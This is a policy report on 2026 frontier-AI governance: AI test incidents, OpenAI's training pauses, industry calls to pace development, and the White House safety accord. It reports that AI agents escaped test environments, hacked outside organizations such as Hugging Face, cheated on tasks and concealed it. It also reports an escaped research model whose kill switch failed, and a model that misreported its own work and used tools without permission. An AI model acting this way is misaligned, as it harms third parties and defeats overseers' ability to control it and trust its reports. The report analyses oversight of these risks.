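Writing a scenario is a good way to find loopholes. Working through what happens when the best model stays inside the company exposes one in the British agreement in *AI 2027*, which otherwise sounds sensible. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) argues that many proposals fail this kind of test because their supporters can't write a plausible story in which the proposal makes things better. Finding a loophole is useful even if the rest of the story never happens.

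The AI 2027 scenario can't be used to estimate how likely the failure it depicts is. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes a trade-off: adding detail makes a story more useful to examine but less likely to come true. If a story depends on five events in a row, and each has a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, there is only a 17 percent chance that all five happen. The writers also chose the committee's 6–4 vote, so it isn't evidence of how a real committee would vote.

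The OpenBrain story also doesn't test the codes now in force, because Kokotajlo and colleagues published it before the European code and SB 53 existed. Real developers have since acted differently from OpenBrain in two ways. In November OpenAI released a model that it had rated High for self-improvement. OpenBrain would probably have kept such a model to itself, but OpenAI's release brought it under the duties that apply at release. Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks even though American rivals were close behind and no leaked memo or government committee forced it to.

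## The 2026 incidents, OpenAI's pause and the calls to slow down

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organizations' computer systems during tests. Developers then faced a milder version of the choice in *AI 2027*, where a company's leaders argue over whether to keep using a model that may be working against them. OpenAI halted some of its training twice and cancelled a model it had planned to release. By mid-September, the heads of several leading American companies were calling for AI development to slow down.

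### Break-ins during testing

The most serious incident happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the agents organized themselves to break out of a closed environment, attacked Hugging Face, cheated on their tasks and concealed what they were doing.

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between July 30 and September 9. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the Claude models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express'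 *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

If-then commitments are poorly suited to these incidents because they rely on tests to reveal a danger, and here the tests caused the harm. To measure a model's hacking skills, a company has to let it attack something, often without its usual safeguards, and the frameworks set few rules for this testing.

OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and the company had not yet given any model that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that the safeguards on the company's public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not been monitoring every training run and test in which models used tools. Anthropic's policy addresses models that pursue their own goals mainly by requiring reports, so a break-in does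 not oblige the company to stop training. Google DeepMind's formal assessment may come after the riskiest tests. Neither Google nor Meta is publicly known to have halted training because of its incident.

The attacks and the publicity around them therefore explain the companies' responses better than the frameworks do. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework." California has since sued OpenAI, and the European Commission has questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic.

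### OpenAI's two pauses and a cancelled model

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models for research work that let them run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28.

OpenAI already had a second reason for caution. On August 7 it determined that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI could be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking skills. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also moved resources to safety work.

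On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. Hours later it began the second pause, halting training of its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the agents had found developer keys for Department of Education data and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, but did not appear to have disclosed anything secret. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to a separate and more worrying event on September 20, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and a kill switch failed. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also attributes the pause to a research model, which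 it says used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). The second pause therefore lasted at most 11 days. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, described the restart. The company had moved this work to offline environments and told its strongest models to attack them. The models found several ways around the barriers. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had reported more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems.

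During the second pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published on September 28. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

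| What OpenAI held back | For how long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models it meant to release | Two weeks, starting in July | The Hugging Face attack |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | The attack and Astra's hacking skills |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until October 1 | A research model that reached the internet |
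| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | Deception and acting without permission |

The Preparedness Framework required only some of this. The first pause began before OpenAI suspected that any model was Critical, and Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. Once OpenAI did suspect it, the framework gave the company a strong reason to delay Astra. It is less clear whether the framework required the September pause, because OpenAI has not publicly rated the research model that escaped. But OpenAI had just declared its containment good enough for a Critical model, so it could hardly carry on when that containment failed.

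The framework may also have ruled out releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, even though it sorts dangers mainly by what a model can do and this model's problem was how it behaved. OpenAI had written in September that a model with Astra's hacking skills needs a very high standard of alignment. If GPT-6.1 was at least as skilled, which seems likely, OpenAI would have struggled to justify releasing it. The company also had a commercial reason to cancel, since customers don't want an assistant that misleads them about its work.

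These are the closest cases so far to a unilateral pause, because OpenAI had no assurance that its rivals would wait. Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic said it saw no reason to slow down because its safeguards were strong enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If OpenAI had a two-month lead, halting all its work for two weeks would have used up about a quarter of that lead. The actual loss was probably smaller, because other research and smaller training runs continued.

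The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers. If the same increase applied to all of OpenAI's computing, monitoring would use a sixth of the total for as long as it continued, while a two-week pause takes up about 4 percent of a year.

Jackson gives OpenAI considerable credit in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The speed of the September restart supports his argument. OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards, and it alone judged when it had met that condition.

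### Warnings from inside the companies

Employees had already asked for a way to slow the whole industry down. In July 2026 they published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 people at frontier companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that automated research could speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

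The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They neither promised to slow down nor asked their employers to. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing these tools voluntarily before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote that pacing would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

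The statement doesn't define pacing precisely. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified capability level. A limit of this kind is easier to enforce than a general promise to slow down, provided everyone can agree on how to measure capability.

Some staff gave up on changing their companies from within. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that he thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports,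 had also quit. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reports that he called the company's culture "broken" and that OpenAI replied it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

The nonprofit lawsuit contains the most specific claim that OpenAI ignored warnings. It alleges that the company already knew its agents were out of control, which is unproven. OpenAI's admission that it was not monitoring all its training runs is more consistent with a failure to check than with prior knowledge, though both could be true.

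The resignations might weaken safety codes. On October 8 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Employees who resign publicly put pressure on a company and alert outsiders that something is wrong. But employees are among the few people who can see whether a company is keeping its promises, so a company that loses its most worried staff may find it easier to break those promises.

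### What companies can do alone, together or only under a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that pausing AI made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He believes an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time for alignment.

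His September essay proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic countries coordinate limits on speed, and that governments then seek agreements with China. A second essay, on November 30, outlined possible legislation for companies at or near the frontier. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes its main elements. The table sorts the proposals in both essays by who would have to act.

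| Proposal | Who has to act | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees | One company | The company chooses the evaluators and can end the arrangement |
| Wait 14 days before a new frontier model helps improve later ones | One company | Rivals don't have to wait |
| Adopt common safety standards and limits on speed | Several companies, with government support | Antitrust law |
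| Make every frontier developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Legislators | Political opposition |
| Let government or licensed testers block releases and internal training | Legislators | Political opposition and a shortage of reliable tests |
| Set capability thresholds that models may not pass without matching gains in safety | Legislators | Measuring capability and safety |
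| Limit the pace of AI development in rival countries | Governments | Checking that the other side complies |

Evaluators inside a company would not slow it down, but the later steps depend on them. In the race models, holding back is safer for a company that would see a rival break away. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what other companies did, and has begun working with them. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "great idea" and said his company would follow. The White House accord later that month recommended similar steps. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that such audits remain voluntary and under company control until companies settle and publish the measures they are committing to.

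A common rule might make the waiting period much longer. Amodei thinks 60 to 90 days would be right for everyone, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links this gap to pressure from investors to keep up in the race. Anthropic calls the shorter wait an experiment and may lengthen it. During the 14 days, staff may use the new model for safety and security work but not for research that would make later models more capable.

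In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He optimistically assumes that, once AI begins to improve itself, it would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei wants. The longer wait could therefore give Amodei roughly the delay he hopes for, if six generations is about right and every leading developer has to observe it.

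In his September essay, Amodei ranks possible agreements with China and other authoritarian countries by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and one to limit self-improving AI harder still. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. The hardest agreement would substantially slow all AI development.

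### The antitrust problem

Companies risk breaking US antitrust law if they agree to slow down. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts treat some agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering their benefits. Lawfare explains that a pause might fall into this category if it worked like a detailed agreement among direct competitors about when to bring products to market. But a credible pause needs that level of detail, since the companies have to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

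An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes four ways to organize a pause when a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree in advance to pause together, let one auditor test all their models, or pause because the law requires it. The proposal identifies antitrust law as a particular obstacle. Pausing under public pressure or by law carries the least legal risk, because each company either decides for itself or obeys a rule. An advance agreement or a shared auditor would give companies more confidence than public pressure alone that their competitors would pause too, but both rely on the kind of agreement that antitrust law may forbid.

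Amodei wants the government to give companies an antitrust waiver. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that this would let a few powerful companies from one country write the rules for everyone. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He is right about steps a company takes alone, but without an exemption or a law, each company has to guess whether the others will take the same steps.

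### Supporters and opponents

Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed Amodei's September call within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented, according to Parekh. Nvidia has a commercial interest in a faster race because it sells the chips that one would require.

The companies calling for restraint also have commercial interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. If everyone slows by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead. David Sacks similarly called the November plan "regulatory capture," accusing a company of using regulation to protect itself from competition.

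That motive would explain Anthropic's support better than Musk's or Altman's, since a frozen ranking would hurt Musk and Altman. It also doesn't fit every proposal equally well, because a rule that blocks models above a capability threshold would stop the leader first and let its rivals catch up. The proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so it would not burden most small ones. Gomez's complaint about who writes the standards is harder to answer, because the leading companies have most of the expertise and a stake in the result.

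President Trump objected that a slowdown would help China. After meeting President Xi in September, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes." Amodei replies that slowing self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute considers a slowdown possible in theory, but she told Huamani and Chan that the necessary coordination between companies and governments was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

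Investors gave another reason for caution about slowing down. AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's first essay, when both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale, while Anthropic went ahead with its own in November. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that AI investment could reach 2.5 percent of US economic output in 2027, so slowing down could affect far more than the companies' shares.

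Some critics thought Amodei's plan did too little. Häggström compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop rather than slow down a little. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If alignment is much harder than Amodei thinks, a few more months between generations may not be enough to solve it.

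### Who slowed down afterwards

OpenAI's releases slowed modestly at most. It published the safety report for GPT-5.6 on July 9, released GPT-6 Astra 56 days later, on September 3, and released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after that, on November 17. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra visibly lengthened the last gap, since a launch in mid-October would have split it into gaps of about six weeks and five weeks.

Other releases show little sign of restraint. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI built Astra with its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips. OpenAI also launched the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models less than two weeks after Altman endorsed the September call. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, describes OpenAI's pace that month as "breakneck."

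Anthropic took longer to act on its own advice. It published the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 eight weeks after Amodei's first essay. It announced its first clear slowdown on November 30, four months after Amodei and hundreds of others signed the employees' statement. Anthropic delayed pretraining, postponed the full internal use of a frontier model, and paused general releases until its misuse classifiers improve.

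Anthropic appears to be using the time to fix security issues. The Straits Times reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 in its internal systems, although the number doesn't show how many were serious. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's company are not publicly known to have delayed a training run or cancelled a release after their leaders endorsed the call.

Altman said AI progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be." Outsiders can't tell from release dates whether a company has slowed down in this sense, because they rarely know what it would otherwise have done. They learned that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October only because it cancelled the launch. Evaluators inside a company could compare its original training schedule with what it did, if they can see its plans as well as its finished models.

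## The White House accord of September 2026

Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed an agreement at the White House on September 29, 2026, about two weeks after he urged developers to slow down together. The agreement does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, also signed it. The six companies promised to check their own safety controls and to let outsiders check them too. They set no dates until December, when they agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year.

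### What the companies signed

The press uses two names for the document. Basu (2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. "Super intelligence" usually means AI that far surpasses people, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that here it just means AI. On the day of the signing, President Trump ordered the federal government to use it in place of the older term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

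The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures. The table is based on Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

| Layer | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways |
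| Internal review team | Check that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| Independent committee of the board | Oversee the other three, receive their reports, and make sure the company fixes problems |

The word "should" leaves some doubt about whether these measures are duties or good practice. The signatories committed to them whether or not they become law, so a company that ignored a layer could hardly argue that it had promised nothing. But the accord has no penalties, gives the government no right to review the audits and does not require anyone to publish the findings. If an auditor found that a company's controls had failed, the board committee would be told, but the public might not be.

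The first layer's one clear strength is that it covers training as well as deployment. The summer's break-ins happened during testing, before release. The fourth layer might also have helped in those cases, because a review team that reports to independent directors can go around executives who dismiss its warnings. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

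However, OpenAI had set up a board committee on safety in 2024, well before it lost control of its agents. A committee can act only on the information it receives, and formally independent directors can still have little power. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the board.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both train their own models and had signed the Seoul pledges and the European code. Smaller American developers such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines did not sign either, nor did any foreign company. Nvidia signed, but the accord covers only the models it trains, not its main business of selling chips to the other signatories and their rivals.

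### What Trump meant by "morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution," according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. He meant that the companies should police themselves. He told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because the models are so complex. That argument is at odds with the accord's third layer, which depends on an outsider getting into the models.

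Trump also promised that the government would "nab" people who use AI for harm, naming the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. Those agencies pursue criminals and spies rather than companies that skip an audit. Duball notes that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to act against a company that misleads the public about its safety practices.

Moral pressure from a president still differs from that of a campaign group, because the administration can hurt companies without a new law. The signatories knew this because the Commerce Department had used its export powers to have Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended in June. In the race model, even an uncertain penalty raises the level of safety a code can sustain. But the companies can't tell what would provoke a penalty, or whether the government would treat companies it likes and dislikes equally. This uncertainty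 gives them more reason to stay on good terms with the White House than to improve their controls.

Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On or around the same day, opponents in the Senate blocked bills that would have imposed mandatory duties on developers, including Senator Mark Warner's proposal for a 45-day access rule. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House report on AI policy, and that consensus was elusive.

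A fixed 45-day wait for outside testing before each release would not necessarily have slowed developers much, since OpenAI's recent flagship releases were already further apart than that. The company could build its next model during the wait, so each launch would come later but the number of launches might stay the same. Unlike the accord, a law requiring the wait would also apply to companies that had not signed.

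The accord states that it may eventually make sense to codify its measures in "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was weighing whether to make the framework binding. Duball, however, describes the accord as a stopgap and Trump as still opposed to federal legislation.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the December deadlines

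Within a week of the signing, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. One of its vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump appointed to chair the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. He brings some knowledge of consumer protection law to the group, but the accord gives the force no power to punish anyone.

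The force got the companies to set dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments that the White House published on December 3, after the force had met with all six companies.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
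| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have independent directors meet as a committee and check compliance |

Companies rushed to publish frameworks just before the Seoul deadline, which suggests that these dates will have some effect. Anyone can check in January whether Meta has named an auditor. The Seoul record also suggests that the quality of the work will vary widely and that a company can miss a deadline without much consequence.

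The last commitment is the weakest, because a company that "aims" to hold a meeting can fail to hold it and still keep its word. More importantly, the audit itself has no due date. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, then receive the first report a year later.

### The auditor problem

Under the December commitments, each company chooses and hires its own auditor, and presumably pays the bill. Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, and the United States has spent decades limiting it. US law makes a committee of a listed company's board, not its managers, responsible for choosing and paying the auditor. It also restricts what else the auditor may sell to the company, and a public body inspects the auditing firms. The accord has a board committee but does not make it responsible for hiring the auditor, and it includes none of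 the other protections.

Avani Desai, who runs the auditing firm Schellman, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. She calls this a critical gap (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). A firm could help design a company's controls and then certify that they work. Two developers could also meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor.

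Suppose two firms bid to audit one developer. The first wants 12 weeks and full access to the environment where the company trains and tests its models. The second offers to finish in four weeks and look only at the public product. Either contract would satisfy the December deadline. The second is cheaper and less likely to produce an embarrassing result, but its auditor would not examine the part of the company where the summer's break-ins began.

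Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another auditing firm, calls for rules to govern his own profession in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argues that a credible market would protect the public and stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Desai and Sullivan both sell audits. Schellman offers the accredited AI assessments that Desai recommends, and strict entry rules would favor established firms over research organizations such as METR, which have more experience with frontier models but may lack formal accreditation. This commercial interest is a reason to doubt some of their remedies, but their main complaint, that definitions are missing, holds regardless of who makes it. Desai also concedes that technical evaluators and professional auditors have complementary skills, and that neither background is enough to assess every part of an AI system.

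An auditor also needs a standard to check the company against, but the companies must hire auditors by December 31 and have until January 31 to put their minimum internal standards in place. An auditor may agree on the scope of the work before knowing what standards the company must meet. Each company also sets its own standards, so one that sets a low standard can pass more easily than one that sets a high standard. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices, which could eventually solve this problem, but they have no deadline for finishing them.

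The third difficulty is that the accord lets each contract determine how much access auditors get. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing the examples missing from the public risk report, so an auditor with less access might have reached a more favorable conclusion. The auditors hired in December could learn a great deal if all six companies give them the employee-level access that Amodei and Altman have endorsed.

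The nuclear industry shows that companies can jointly fund their own inspections and still take them seriously. But a utility can't replace the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with a more lenient inspector or hide a bad grade from its peers. Six separate auditors reporting privately to six boards would not produce comparable grades or peer pressure.

### The case for the accord

The libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it a path toward a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step," but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

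Speed is a good argument for self-regulation in this case. Congress had debated AI for years without passing a general safety law, while the six companies set dates 65 days after signing the accord. Technical standards for monitoring AI agents barely exist yet, and companies can revise a poor standard faster than legislators can amend a law. The companies also know the most about how the controls fail, because they build them.

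The signatories presented the accord as a first step. Zuckerberg said it "isn't the only thing we will ever do" and stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. Amodei called it only "a start" and said the companies needed to work together to win the AI race safely. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that safety and innovation do not conflict, because "safety is how trust is earned." David Sacks was more satisfied than most of them, and credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

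Huang's argument works well for controls that customers can notice. A business will not give an AI agent access to its accounts if it fears that the agent will break into other companies' systems. The argument works less well for rare catastrophic risks, which customers can't observe.

The accord's greatest strength may be its signatories. Meta refused to sign any part of the European code, and xAI accepted only one of its three chapters. Both have now agreed to outside audits and to oversight by independent directors. The race models suggest that a code does the most good when it binds the developers just behind the leader. In July, Meta and xAI also received some of the worst safety grades among American developers.

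The accord changes less for Anthropic, which already publishes a safety roadmap and has let METR review its risk reports. OpenAI, too, has a board committee and has let outsiders test its monitoring. For these companies the new promises mostly match what they already do, as the White House pledges of 2023 did for the leaders of that time. But the accord goes beyond American law in one respect. California requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to hire any.

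### If capabilities jump

The accord contains no capability thresholds or if-then commitments, so nothing in it takes effect when a model becomes much more capable. The first layer should detect a new ability, and the company should then fix any problem its monitoring reveals. But the company has no deadline for the fix and no duty to stop training or using the model in the meantime.

In the autumn of 2026, between the accord's signing and its first deadline, OpenAI released the first model it had rated High for self-improvement, and Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for automating AI research. Neither event changed what any signatory had to do under the accord.

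The text names cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks and covers alignment more generally, though it does not treat automated research as a separate danger. A company that really monitors its models' alignment throughout training still has some chance of noticing a model that sabotages the research it is doing. But a signatory that defined deployment as external release, as OpenBrain did in *AI 2027*, could leave its internal research agents outside the controls once their training was over.

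Audits would struggle to keep up even at the present pace. If an auditor starts on December 31 and takes three months, about as long as METR's October review took to appear, its report will arrive at the end of March 2027, six months after the signing. At its recent rate, OpenAI would release two or three flagship models in those six months. Desai mentions a new scheme, from an accountants' institute and an AI certification company, that retests AI agents every quarter. This is frequent for an audit but slightly slower than OpenAI's release cycle.

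However, an audit of controls stays valid for longer than an audit of a model. If the auditor confirms that a company records everything its agents do and that somebody reads the alerts, the finding may also hold for the next model. It would stop holding once a new model learned to evade the monitoring, and yearly or quarterly checks are most likely to miss that kind of change.

### If a rival moves ahead

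The accord has no competitor clause. A signatory has the same duties whether it is ahead of its competitors or behind them, even after a Chinese breakthrough. On paper, this makes the accord more resistant to competitive pressure than the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the companies don't need an escape clause, because none of the duties requires them to delay a model and nobody can penalize them for ignoring a duty.

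Audits reduce a developer's lead only slightly, so the companies could probably continue them even in a close race. Monitoring is a greater burden because it uses computing power that could otherwise go to research. If a rival caught up, a company could recover some of that computing power by monitoring fewer of its training runs. It would still have internal controls, a review team, an auditor and a board committee, and only people who saw the audit would know that the controls had weakened.

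Published audits could have eased this pressure by showing each company how its rivals' safeguards compared with its own. The signatories could still exchange their findings at their regular meetings, but they have not said they will. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that the race itself drives unsafe decisions. He thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race can reduce the risks.

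The accord does even less about foreign competition. Days after agreeing with President Xi to set up a dialogue on AI, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports. Bessent's seat on the Super Intelligence Force links it to the talks with Beijing, since he has pushed for the two countries to warn each other about serious incidents. But the accord does not require signatories to warn anyone, at home or abroad, when they lose control of a model.
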